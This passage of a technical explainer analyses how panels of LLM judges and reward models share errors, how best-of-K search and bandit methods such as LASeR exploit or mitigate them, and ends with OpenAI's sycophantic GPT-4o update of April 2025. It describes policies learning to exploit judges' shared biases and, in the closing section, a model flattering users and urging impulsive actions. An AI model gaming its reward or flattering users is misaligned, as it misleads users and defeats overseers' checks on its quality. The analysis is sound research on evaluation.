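Four judges with r = 0.5 are equivalent to 4/2.5 = 1.6 independent ones. J_eff cannot exceed 1/r, so even a thousand such judges are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

### What real panels are worth

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine language models from seven families. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 pairs, and their majority label counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent judges. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such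 pair. The panel's unanimous answers were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Choosing judges from different companies helped surprisingly little. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation (0.60). Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more correlated. Difficult items explain some of the correlation, since everyone tends to get them wrong, but Kohli estimates that panels of ten people are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on the same kinds of task.

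Most of those models are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges. This fits an earlier survey, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. A pool of six frontier judges was equivalent to 1.88 independent judges, and adding five small open-weight models raised this to 3.83. The larger pool's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone, so a higher effective number of judges does not always mean a more accurate panel.

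The effective number can rise even as a panel gets worse. Hossain and colleagues simulated a flaw shared by a subgroup of judges by reversing the reference labels on pairs where judges with a strong bias towards one answer position already backed the losing response. More of the majority verdicts were then wrong, but correlation among the votes fell and the apparent effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0.

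The formula uses only the correlations between pairs of judges, which don't determine how often all the judges fail together. For example, three judges might each be wrong on half of a set of hard responses, with the first two erring independently. If the third is wrong exactly when the first two differ, the three are never all wrong. If it is wrong exactly when the first two match, all three are wrong a quarter of the time. Every pairwise correlation is zero in both cases. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a similar gap among 67 language models solving maths problems. All 67 failed together on 5.2% of the problems, while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. For best-of-K, responses that fool every judge are the most dangerous because their average score is high.

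Majority voting can also be less accurate than the best judge on the panel. On a second set of sentence pairs, Kohli's best judge was right 84.2% of the time and the panel 77.7%. Weighting each vote by the judge's measured accuracy did not change the panel's result. Exponential weights would have done better here, though it needs the true label after every item. With nine judges and 1,000 items, its expected number of mistakes is at most √(500 ln 9), or about 33, above the best judge's 158. That gives at most 191 expected mistakes, compared with 223 for the majority vote.

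### Why disagreement cannot reveal shared error

Developers would like to estimate shared error without labels, and disagreement between judges is the obvious place to look. Define the disagreement about a response as the variance of its J scores around their mean. If the judges have the same offset, its average value is

E[D] = s²(1 − r)(J−1)/J

With four judges and s = 1, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the average disagreement from 0.375 to 0.075, so the panel looks more certain. But its average becomes less reliable, because the variance of the average error rises from 0.625 to 0.925.

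Disagreement and the variance of the average error always add up to s². A developer who knew s² could therefore subtract the disagreement from it to find the shared error, but measuring s² requires knowing the true quality of the responses.

Afrin and Shihab prove that a developer cannot determine the judges' shared error from the scores alone. They take any function h(a) that averages zero over the policy's responses, add it to the true quality q(a), and subtract it from every judge's error eᵢ(a). The two changes cancel, so the scores and anything a developer could calculate from them stay the same, even though the shared error has changed by −h(a).

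For example, suppose four judges all give a hesitant answer 0.5 and a confident answer 0.8. The confident answer may be better by 0.3, or the two may be equally good and every judge overrates confidence by 0.3. Adding judges with the same weakness would produce more scores of 0.5 and 0.8.

*CARE* (2026) adds assumptions that, if they hold, can separate true quality from the judges' shared error without labels. It models the scores as depending on both true quality and hidden confounders, such as length or style, that affect several judges at once. The substitution argument implies that the scores alone cannot confirm these assumptions.

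Disagreement between judges may still be useful for finding ambiguous prompts or badly calibrated judges, but its value for choosing training data is less clear. In a small pilot, Afrin and Shihab compared policies trained on the prompts where judges disagreed most with policies trained on random prompts. The difference averaged 0.023 over three training runs, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.069.

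### Noise in the outside measure

Shared error therefore has to be measured against something outside the panel, such as human ratings, a stronger judge or a checkable answer. These outside measures are rarely perfect, and their mistakes look exactly like errors that all the judges share. If the outside measure overrates a response by 0.3, every judge on the panel appears to underrate it by an extra 0.3. Noise with variance τ² in the outside measure therefore adds τ² to the apparent variance of the panel's average error, but doesn't change the disagreement between judges.

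Errors that judges share are hard to distinguish from noise in human votes. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026), language models re-judged 4,000 pairs of chatbot responses on which a user had already voted. Among pairs where three judges from different companies all had a clear preference, all three contradicted the user in 15.8% of cases, compared with the 3.5% expected if they had contradicted users independently. But each pair had only one vote, and if that user happened to prefer the worse response, every competent judge would contradict the vote. When Han and Kim compared whole chatbots, which averages over many votes, the same three judges shared only one wrong conclusion out of 23. Voter noise probably explains a good part of the 15.8%.

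Two outside measures are enough to remove the distortion if their noise is independent. The developer computes the panel's average error against each measure separately and takes the covariance of the two results, which removes the independent noise terms. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab with a true variance of 0.625, a single measure with noise of variance 1 gave an estimate of 1.626, and two such measures gave 0.623.

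Finding two suitable measures is the hard part. Afrin and Shihab tried reward models built on Llama and Mistral, and the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one of them must measure quality poorly on open-ended prompts, which also lack checkable answers.

### How much best-of-K can overstate quality

The bound on best-of-K needs one assumption about large errors. For every number λ, the expected value of exp(λzₖ) must be at most exp(λ²v/2), where zₖ is the average error ē on the k-th response. Statisticians call such errors sub-Gaussian because their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. The variance of the average error is at most v, and equals v if the errors are normal.

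The proof resembles the one for exponential weights. It bounds the largest of the K errors by way of a sum of exponentials. For any λ > 0, Jensen's inequality gives

E[max zₖ] ≤ (1/λ) ln E[exp(λ max zₖ)]

The exponential of the largest error is one of the K terms exp(λzₖ), so it is no larger than their sum. Each term averages at most exp(λ²v/2), and hence

E[max zₖ] ≤ (1/λ) ln(K exp(λ²v/2)) = (ln K)/λ + λv/2

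The choice λ = √(2 ln K / v) makes the right-hand side as small as possible:

E[max zₖ] ≤ √(2v ln K)

The selected response has some error zₖ, which cannot exceed the largest. Its average score therefore overstates its true quality, in expectation, by at most

b̄ + √(2v ln K)

The K errors need not be independent of each other. K enters the bound through a logarithm, as the number of experts does in the bound for exponential weights, so the bound grows slowly as the search covers more responses.

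A similar argument limits the loss of quality. The selected response scored at least as high as the truly best of the K, so its quality is lower by at most the difference between their errors. The offset b̄ cancels in that difference, which is at most the largest error minus the smallest and has an expected value of at most 2√(2v ln K).

The table below uses s = 1, r = 0.5 and K = 16 (ln K ≈ 2.77). It gives the search term √(2v ln K) for panels of different sizes, assuming normal errors. The last two columns give the actual values if true quality is also normal with variance 1 and the responses are independent.

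| Judges | v | Search term in the bound | Actual overstatement | Quality lost relative to the best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.35 | 1.25 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 1.86 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Infinitely many | 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.72 | 0.32 |

Going from one judge to four brings about 70% of the improvement that averaging can ever bring, but searching over more responses quickly cancels that improvement. With infinitely many judges and K = 256, the search term is 2.35, the same as with one judge and K = 16.

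The bound is loose in this example, especially for lost quality. With four judges, it allows a loss of 3.72, but the actual loss is 0.38. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and K, with 50,000 prompts each. Overstatement reached at most 56% of its bound, and lost quality at most 12%. The bound on the largest error is nearly exact for independent normal errors and large K, but the response with the largest error often has mediocre quality and doesn't win.

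### When large errors are rare

The search term can be far too low when the assumption about tails fails. Suppose a panel's average score is accurate except on one response in 1,000, which it overrates by a full point, enough to beat any accurately scored response. The variance of the error is only about 0.001, and using this for v with K = 1,000 gives a search term of 0.12. But the policy has a 63% chance of writing at least one such response in 1,000 attempts, so the expected overstatement is about 0.63. A developer who tested the panel on a few hundred ordinary responses might never see the flaw.

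Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study the case where a developer knows only the reward model's mean squared error, ε². They show that the quality lost by best-of-K can then grow in proportion to √K × ε instead of √(ln K), so that sampling more responses eventually does harm. They also propose a method that accepts a response with a probability that rises in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold, instead of always taking the top-scored response. This method's guarantee does not get worse as K grows.

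A flaw that appears once in 1,000 responses rarely matters in best-of-4 but is likely to decide the outcome in best-of-1,000. Reinforcement learning searches much harder than either, because it makes flaws that score well more common in later responses.

### Regret for a single selection

Afrin and Shihab call the lost quality "regret", but unlike external regret, it is measured for a single selection and relative to the best of the K responses rather than the best judge.

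In the normal example with four judges, the developer loses 0.38 per prompt on average, or about 3,800 over 10,000 prompts. This average does not fall as the selection is repeated, whereas the average external regret under exponential weights shrinks towards zero. But the best-of-K bound compares the choice with the best available response, which is a more useful standard than the best judge when all the judges are poor.

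### Testing all 31 panels

Afrin and Shihab also tested real reward models under search. In one test, a panel of four reward models from three families was equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. With K = 32, overstatement fell from 1.19 with a single judge to 0.80 with the panel when one small model wrote the responses, and from 1.27 to 0.69 when another did. Quality loss fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45, respectively. They tested only one panel of four, so the choice of judges may account for some of the difference.

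A second test used all 31 panels that five reward models can form, to separate the effect of the number of judges from the effect of which judges were on the panel. A model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each of 320 school mathematics problems. Quality was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The test used 200 of the problems to set weights and estimate variances, and the other 120 for the final comparison.

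The full panel chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single judge (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). With prompt offsets subtracted, the panel reduced overstatement by 0.107 (0.080 to 0.139). So averaging mostly made the scores less inflated and improved the choice of answer only a little.

The next table shows how each rule for combining the five judges performed on the 120 problems. A perfect selector would have found a correct answer for 44 of them.

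| Rule | Problems with a correct answer selected |
|---|---|
| Minimum score | 13 |
| Mean with a penalty for disagreement | 13 |
| Weights based on error covariance | 13 |
| Plain mean | 12 |
| *CARE* | 11 |
| Best single judge on the earlier problems | 9 |

The leading rules each solved only one more problem than the plain mean, a difference that chance could easily explain. The test could have missed a moderate advantage because the small model rarely wrote a correct answer. Still, every rule left at least 31 solvable problems unsolved, so the choice of weights was not the main obstacle. The best single judge's scores also overstated quality by 0.104 more than the plain mean did.

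Afrin and Shihab used the same data to try to replace the tail assumption with a measured guarantee. If scores lie in a known range, a version of the theorem needs only an upper limit on the variance of the panel's error, which developers can estimate from pairs of responses and two outside measures. The estimated variance was typically 0.017, but they had only 80 pairs, so the safety margin was 0.61. All 855 guarantees they computed were valid but uninformative, because each allowed the largest loss possible on the scale. Shrinking the margin to the size of the variance would take about 100,000 pairs.

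### Search that reacts to the scores

In the basic theorem, the policy draws all K responses from the same distribution. Afrin and Shihab extend the theorem to searches that use earlier scores to decide what to try next. The same bounds hold if, given everything that has happened so far, the error on the next response averages zero and meets the tail condition. They warn that repeated training can break this requirement, and that their result does not cover cases where the policy and judges change together.

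Suppose all the judges overrate a confident tone by 0.4, and after 100 attempts the search learns to write every later response in that tone. The next error now averages 0.4 instead of zero, so the condition fails. A developer could restore it by recalculating the offset for the new policy, but the 0.4 would then become part of b̄, which cancels from the bound on lost quality. The bound would correctly imply that the selected response is nearly as good as the best of the K, but the judges would still overrate all K.

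The same difficulty affects calibrating judges once and reusing the result. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a judge's error rates on one agent's records do not in general carry over to another agent. It recommends correcting a judge's verdicts only where the calibration data cover the new agent's behaviour, and checking a random sample against better evidence. After another thousand training steps, a policy may differ from its earlier version as much as one agent differs from another. A trick it has learned against one monitor may also work on others.

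Limiting how far the policy moves from its starting model preserves a weaker guarantee. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that a policy's average reward can exceed its starting model's by at most an amount proportional to the square root of the KL divergence between them, provided the reward has sub-Gaussian tails under the starting model. The same inequality applies to the judges' average error. If the judges stay fixed, training can raise the overstatement by at most √(2v × KL), however the policy adapts. For the four judges in the example, a divergence of 1 allows an increase of about 1.1, and a divergence of 10 allows 3.5. Since v describes errors on the starting model's responses, a developer can measure it before training, although the measurement is most likely to miss the rare large errors that matter most.

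## LASeR: a bandit that chooses the reward model during training

The bounds for best-of-K assume that the judges stay fixed. *LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024), an algorithm from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, switches between judges during training. It picks one reward model from a pool for each small batch of prompts and learns from the results which one to pick next. It uses only one at a time because running several large models takes a lot of compute and their scores often conflict. However, this gives the learner less feedback, which weakens the regret bound.

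### Learning from one judge at a time

Under bandit feedback, the learner observes only the loss of the expert it followed. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", where a gambler who pulls one lever doesn't learn what the others would have paid.

The learner can still use exponential weights if it estimates the losses it doesn't observe. It draws one expert according to the weights and sets

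ℓ̂ᵢ(t) = ℓᵢ(t) / pᵢ(t) if it drew expert i, and 0 otherwise

This estimate is correct on average, because pᵢ × (ℓᵢ/pᵢ) = ℓᵢ, but it is noisy. If an expert has a 10% share and a loss of 0.5, its estimated loss is 5 in one round out of ten and 0 in the others.

Hoeffding's lemma doesn't cover estimates this large. The inequality exp(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2, which holds for x ≥ 0, can replace it in the proof. For the learner's expected regret against any one expert, this gives

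E[regret] ≤ (ln N)/η + (η/2) Σₜ E[Σᵢ pᵢ(t) ℓ̂ᵢ(t)²]

Since the learner draws expert i with probability pᵢ, the expected value of the inner sum is Σᵢ pᵢ · pᵢ · (ℓᵢ/pᵢ)² = Σᵢ ℓᵢ², which is at most N. The bound is therefore (ln N)/η + ηTN/2, and the best choice of η makes it √(2TN ln N). This is the core of the Exp3 algorithm.

With four judges and 10,000 rounds, the bandit bound is 333, compared with 83 under full feedback. The bandit bound also grows much faster with the number of judges. With 400 judges, it is 6,923, while the full-feedback bound is only 173. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that no algorithm can do much better, because for every learner there are losses that make its expected regret at least about 0.14√(TN). They attribute the extra regret to exploration, the rounds a learner must use to estimate how good the other experts are.

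A developer can also consult more than one expert per round without consulting all of them. *Advice-Efficient Prediction with Expert Advice* (2013) gives a regret bound of order √((N/M) T ln N) for a learner that consults M of the N experts in each round. Running two judges per round instead of one therefore doubles the number of judge calls and lowers the bound by a factor of about 1.4.

### How LASeR works

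Nguyen and colleagues mainly trained Llama-3-8B, using four reward models with 7 billion parameters each: Zephyr, Qwen1.5, Eurus and OLMo. Each round handles a batch of 16 prompts:

1. The policy turns each prompt into a list of 4,096 numbers, and the average over the batch becomes the context c.
2. The bandit uses c to pick one reward model.
3. The policy writes 30 responses to each prompt, the chosen reward model scores them, and the scores determine the better and worse response in each of ten pairs per prompt.
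4. The policy trains on these pairs.
5. The bandit receives the negative of the training loss as its own reward for having picked that reward model.

The bandit algorithm is LinUCB, which predicts each reward model's result as a linear function of the context. It picks the reward model k with the highest value of

c·θₖ + α √(cᵀ Aₖ⁻¹ c)

The first term is the predicted result, with coefficients θₖ that the algorithm fits to earlier rounds. The second is an uncertainty bonus. The matrix Aₖ records the contexts in which the algorithm has already tried reward model k, and the bonus is large for contexts unlike those, so LinUCB occasionally tries reward models that it has little data on.

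The training loss comes from direct preference optimisation. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, it is

−ln σ(βu), with u = ln(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − ln(π(l)/π_ref(l))

Here π is the current policy, π_ref is its version from the previous iteration, β is a constant, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The loss is small when w is much more likely relative to l under π than under π_ref. On reasoning tasks, the loss also includes the average negative log probability per token of the preferred response. LASeR uses the losses from earlier rounds to rescale the loss to between 0 and 1, then passes it to the bandit.

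### Results

The table shows accuracy in per cent on three benchmarks: StrategyQA (common-sense reasoning), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU (exam questions).

| Method | StrategyQA | GSM8K | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASeR | 85.96 | 74.75 | 68.24 | 76.32 |
| Pairs on which the reward models agree most | 84.03 | 73.85 | 68.35 | 75.41 |
| Best single reward model in hindsight | 84.79 | 73.07 | 67.53 | 75.13 |
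| Best single reward model by leaderboard | 84.29 | 73.16 | 67.15 | 74.87 |
| Random reward model for each batch | 84.37 | 71.99 | 67.85 | 74.74 |
| All four, with weights learned online | 83.25 | 72.04 | 66.85 | 74.05 |
| Mean score of all four | 82.96 | 70.94 | 67.04 | 73.65 |

LASeR beat training on the mean score by 2.67 points and took half as long to train. It also beat the best single reward model in hindsight by 1.19 points. Over five training runs, the standard deviation of its accuracy was below 0.3 points on each benchmark, so its gains over the leaderboard choice are unlikely to be luck. On open-ended prompts from real users, a GPT-4o grader rated LASeR's responses above the mean-score policy's 72.69% of the time and above the leaderboard-choice policy's 56.34% of the time.

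The ensemble with online weights is the method in the table closest to exponential weights. It used the multiplicative weights algorithm, which is closely related, and did little better than the plain mean.

The choice of bandit algorithm hardly mattered. Average accuracy was 76.39% with Exp3, which ignores the prompts, so choosing a reward model to suit each batch seems to have added little on these benchmarks. It may matter more for mixed prompts. On the user prompts, LASeR used the Qwen reward model about half the time for mathematics but relied more on OLMo and Eurus for creative writing, which matches the reward models' leaderboard scores in those categories.

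Nguyen and colleagues also tested LASeR with unreliable scores. They added random noise to the reward models' scores on GSM8K and compared LASeR with a method that uses the reward models in a fixed order. At a noise level of 0.3, accuracy fell by 0.55 points with LASeR, 0.26 with its Exp3 version and 1.6 with the fixed order. In another test, they used a pool of automatic measures of reasoning quality and added some that correlate poorly with human labels. LASeR lost 0.13 points, compared with 2.15 for the fixed order.

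LASeR handles random noise relatively easily. Noise makes a reward model's rankings inconsistent, so the policy has trouble fitting them, the training loss stays high, and the bandit learns to avoid that reward model. A consistent bias doesn't keep the loss high in this way, so the bandit doesn't learn to avoid a reward model that has one.

### What the regret bound covers

Nguyen and colleagues do not prove a regret bound for LASeR. LinUCB assumes a fixed linear relationship between context and expected reward, which is doubtful when the policy keeps changing. The Exp3 version is easier to defend because its bound allows the losses to change. If each of ten iterations covers GSM8K's 6,750 training problems once, the bandit makes about 4,200 choices, one per batch. With four reward models and a well-chosen learning rate, expected regret would be at most about 216, or 0.05 per batch on the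 rescaled loss.

But this regret is in training loss, which measures how easily the policy fits a reward model's rankings, not whether those rankings are right.

Suppose reward model A always prefers the longer response, which is the better one in half of all pairs. Reward model B judges correctness and is right on 90% of pairs. The policy quickly learns to favour length and reaches a βu of 3 on A's pairs. Correctness is harder to learn, so the policy reaches only 0.5 on B's pairs. For simplicity, let each round have one pair.

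| Reward model | Training loss per round | Training loss over 1,000 rounds | Wrong rankings in 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (length) | 0.049 | 49 | 500 |
| B (correctness) | 0.474 | 474 | 100 |

A learner that always picks A has zero regret in training loss but a regret of 400 in wrong rankings. A learner that always picks B makes the fewest wrong rankings, but its regret in training loss is about 425. A better bandit algorithm, or full feedback on the training loss of both reward models, would only lead the learner to A sooner.

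The bandit's choices may also reinforce themselves. Each time the bandit picks A, the policy gets better at fitting A's rankings, which can lower A's loss in the next round.

Nguyen and colleagues reasonably reply that preference training usually starts from a policy that can already distinguish good responses from bad ones to some extent. They checked this on RewardBench, a set of response pairs with human-verified labels, and found that Llama-3-8B usually gave the better response a slightly higher probability. Correct rankings should be easier for such a policy to fit than wrong ones, so a low loss is some evidence that a reward model's rankings are correct.

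The reply is stronger for the preference loss than for the extra term used on reasoning tasks. At the start of an iteration, π and π_ref are the same model, so u is zero and the preference loss is ln 2, about 0.69, for every ranking, right or wrong. The policy's initial competence can therefore affect this loss only through how fast the policy learns. The extra term depends on initial competence directly, because it is lower when the reward model prefers responses that were already likely under the policy, including some that merely reflect the policy's own habits. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the bandit could wrongly favour a reward model built on the same base model as the policy. They also say that LASeR needs at least one reward model whose scores correlate positively with human judgement on each prompt.

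LASeR also tests true correctness as the bandit's reward, using the difference in accuracy between preferred and rejected responses. Average accuracy fell to 73.87%, lower than with random choice. This is odd, because information about correctness shouldn't make the choice worse than random. The signal may have been too coarse, because the difference is zero whenever both responses in a pair are right or both are wrong, which gives the bandit no information about the reward model.

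### How often the chosen judge is right

A more direct test is to count how often the chosen reward model ranks a pair of responses correctly. Wu and Lu (2025), in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, did this with 2,939 pairs with human-verified labels. Each method chose which of four newer reward models would rank each pair.

BayesianRouter starts with a router trained on 50,402 labelled pairs to predict which reward model will be right. During policy training, it adjusts these predictions using the training loss. It explores by Thompson sampling, which randomly draws a plausible performance value for each reward model and picks the model with the highest value.

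| Method | Pairs ranked correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| BayesianRouter | 88.23 |
| Router trained on labelled pairs, no later adjustment | 87.92 |
| Best single reward model | 87.65 |
| BayesianRouter without the labelled pairs | 85.68 |
| Majority vote of all four | 85.64 |
| LASeR | 85.54 |
| Random choice | 84.48 |

Feedback from the training loss alone added about one percentage point over random choice, whereas the labelled pairs added more than three. LASeR did worse than using the best reward model throughout. It also did worse than the best single reward model on all five benchmarks in Wu and Lu's main training experiments, which contradicts the original results. One possible reason is that LinUCB often settled on one reward model after a few batches. The pools of reward models and the training settings also differed from the original ones.

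Another of their experiments supports Nguyen and colleagues' reply. Wu and Lu ran all four reward models on every pair and rewarded the bandit when the model it chose had a training loss no higher than the average of the four. The share of correct rankings rose from 85.68% to 87.72% without any labelled pairs. So the training loss is informative about accuracy, at least when the learner can compare reward models on the same pair instead of on batches of different difficulty. But this comparison requires running every model in the pool.

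Even this test's conditions favor the training loss. Wu and Lu left out the pairs that all four reward models got wrong, and they took the responses from a fixed dataset, so no policy had learned to exploit the reward models.

### The price of true labels

A guarantee about true quality requires true labels for at least some rounds. *Minimizing regret with label efficient prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2005) studies a learner that sees the true outcome only when it requests it, and can make only a limited number of requests. The paper gives matching upper and lower bounds on the lowest regret achievable with a given number of requests.

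In each round, the learner asks for the true label with probability ε = m/T, so it uses m labels in expectation. When it gets a label, it computes every judge's loss, divides these losses by ε, and updates the weights. Otherwise, it leaves the weights unchanged.

The proof for bandits carries over with one change. The estimated loss is now ℓᵢ/ε with probability ε and 0 otherwise, so its squared value averages at most 1/ε, or T/m. This gives

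E[regret] ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT²/(2m)

and with the best η, expected regret is at most T√(2 ln N / m). Per round, that is √(2 ln N / m), which does not depend on how long training lasts. A thousand labels give the same average guarantee over a million rounds as over 10,000.

As with full feedback, averaging the judges' scores and measuring squared error removes the second term. The learning rate can be as high as ε/2, so regret is at most 2T ln N / m. The table gives both bounds per round for four judges.

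| Expected number of true labels | Following one judge at random | Averaging scores, squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.167 | 0.028 |
| 1,000 | 0.053 | 0.0028 |
| 10,000 | 0.017 | 0.0003 |

Following one judge also saves compute, because the learner has to run the whole pool only when it gets a label. With 1,000 labels over 10,000 rounds, it needs about 13,000 judgements instead of 40,000.

The learner must choose at random which rounds get labelled, and the policy must not be able to predict them. If a developer labelled only the first 1,000 rounds, a judge that was reliable early on could keep most of the weight after the policy had learned to exploit it.

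The effort needed to collect 1,000 labels depends on the task. A program can check answers to school mathematics with almost no effort, but an expert might need an hour to assess a long research report. User ratings are much easier to collect, but they measure what users like rather than true quality.

A learner can use fewer labels by asking for them more often when the experts disagree. Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023) analyze this approach for yes-or-no verdicts in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*. If experts with a share x of the total weight say yes, the learner asks for a label with a probability of roughly 4x(1−x), so it asks almost every time on an even split and about a fifth of the time on a 95–5 split. The usual bound on expected regret, 83 in the running example, still holds. In the worst case, the learner still needs labels in a fixed proportion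 of rounds, but if one expert is clearly better than the rest, the number of labels grows only with about the square root of T.

Like the algorithm by Zhao and colleagues, this method rarely has the developer check a response when all the judges agree. The developer might therefore take a long time to notice a serious error that all the judges share.

Labels are more useful if they arrive in time to correct the decision. In *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries*, Russo, Celli and colleagues (2024) give the example of a platform that can send only some posts to human moderators. A review determines what to do with the post and shows how well each automatic option would have done. With four options, 10,000 posts and 1,000 reviews, their bound on regret is about 277, compared with 527 for the basic label-efficient method. But they assume that the posts do not depend on the platform's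 earlier decisions, which is unrealistic for a policy that trains on those decisions.

### Tuning the weights on 200 examples

Another option is to collect true labels once, tune the judges' weights on them, and then leave the weights fixed. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, do this for selection among K responses. SLOP stands for "sharpened logarithmic opinion pool". It gives response y the score

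Σᵢ ωᵢ sᵢ(y) − s₁(y)

where sᵢ(y) is judge i's score and ωᵢ its weight. The judges can be reward models or ordinary language models, whose score is the log probability they give to the response. Judge 1 is the model that wrote the responses. The formula subtracts its score once because responses that it considers likely already turn up more often among the K. SLOP then either takes the highest-scoring response or picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores.

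Wang and colleagues start with all weights at 1, then adjust them in small steps to increase the average true quality the weights would achieve on a small set of prompts with known answers. Unlike LASeR, this method sets the weights directly from those answers.

The weights can be negative. In one experiment, a model answered multiple-choice science questions with the help of an artificial reward model whose accuracy the experimenters could set. They used 200 questions for tuning and 4,041 for testing. When the reward model's accuracy was below about 40%, roughly what random guessing would achieve, its weight became negative, so its preference for an answer counted against that answer. The combination was then more accurate than the answering model alone.

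Negative weights can also make sense for judges that are right more than half the time. Wang and colleagues analyse choices between two responses, where each judge's score for the correct response minus its score for the other has a normal distribution. If μ is the vector of average differences and Σ is the covariance matrix of the differences, the best weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹μ. Suppose a strong judge has an average difference of 1 and a weak judge 0.3, both with variance 1, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The best weights are in the ratio 0.76 to −0.50. The strong judge alone is right 84% of the time, the weak judge 62%, their sum with equal weights 75%, and their sum with the best weights 90%. The best weights improve accuracy because subtracting the weak judge's score removes part of the error the judges share.

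Exponential weights cannot do this, because its weights are never negative. But SLOP has no regret bound.

On GSM8K, four small language models judged the responses, and each model in turn generated them. Wang and colleagues tuned the weights on 200 problems and tested them on another 1,119. The next table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over values of K up to 200.

| Model writing the responses | Single response | Equal weights | Strongest best-of-K baseline | SLOP, highest score |
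|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 55.5 | 59.4 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 56.0 | 63.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 71.6 | 75.5 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.3 | 84.5 | 84.3 |

Tuning helped most when a weak model wrote the responses. Tuning then gave a large weight to Phi-3.5, the strongest of the four. Much of the gain therefore probably came from learning which judge to trust. When Phi-3.5 wrote the responses, tuning made no difference.

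On many tasks, the method would take more work than the figure of 200 examples suggests. Tuning uses up to 200 responses to each of 200 problems, so it may need the true quality of up to 40,000 responses. In mathematics, a program can compute all of these from 200 known answers, but for essays or research plans, people might have to rate every response. Wang and colleagues used small models, tested only question answering and mathematics, and left safety objectives to future work.

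SLOP also leaves the model that writes the responses unchanged. If a developer used the tuned score as a training reward, the policy's responses would shift away from those used to tune the weights. A negative weight could be a particular problem, since it would reward the policy for writing responses that the judge scores low.

Results for Wu and Lu's router suggest that labelled data can lose much of its value outside the datasets it came from. On new pairs from one of its training datasets, the router's choice was right 90.3% of the time, compared with 81.4% for the best single reward model. On pairs from a different benchmark, its lead shrank from 8.9 points to 0.3.

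## The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had started flattering people. Among other changes, OpenAI had added users' ratings to the reward signals it trained the model on. The model can influence these ratings by being pleasant, which it can't do with an answer key.

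OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted the week the update was withdrawn, called the updated model's responses "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published in May, added that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that when one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

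The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. The full rollback started on Monday 28 April, took about a day and restored a version from late March. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that version was itself one of the updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called too sycophantic, so the rollback undid only the latest update.

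### The reward mix

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI rates each response with several reward signals, which cover whether it is correct, helpful, safe, in line with the company's published rules for model behaviour, and liked by users. People choose the signals and their relative weights.

The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

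Changes that are harmless individually can together make a flattering response outscore a candid one. Suppose the primary signal puts the candid response 0.2 ahead, and each of two changes moves the total score 0.12 towards flattery. The candid response still leads by 0.08 after either change alone, but the flattering one leads by 0.04 after both.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what training does with such a lead. In idealised training with a KL penalty, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times exp(βr), where r is its reward and β is the strength of training. If all flattering responses get one score and all candid responses another, then

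odds of flattery after training = odds before × exp(βΔ)

where Δ is the flattering response's lead. Take β = 10 and a starting model that flatters 20% of the time. Training on the primary signal alone reduces this to 3%. With one of the two changes it is 10%, still less than before training, but with both it is 27%. A developer who tested the changes separately would have seen nothing alarming.

### What the tests showed

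OpenAI's offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations required for release tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users.

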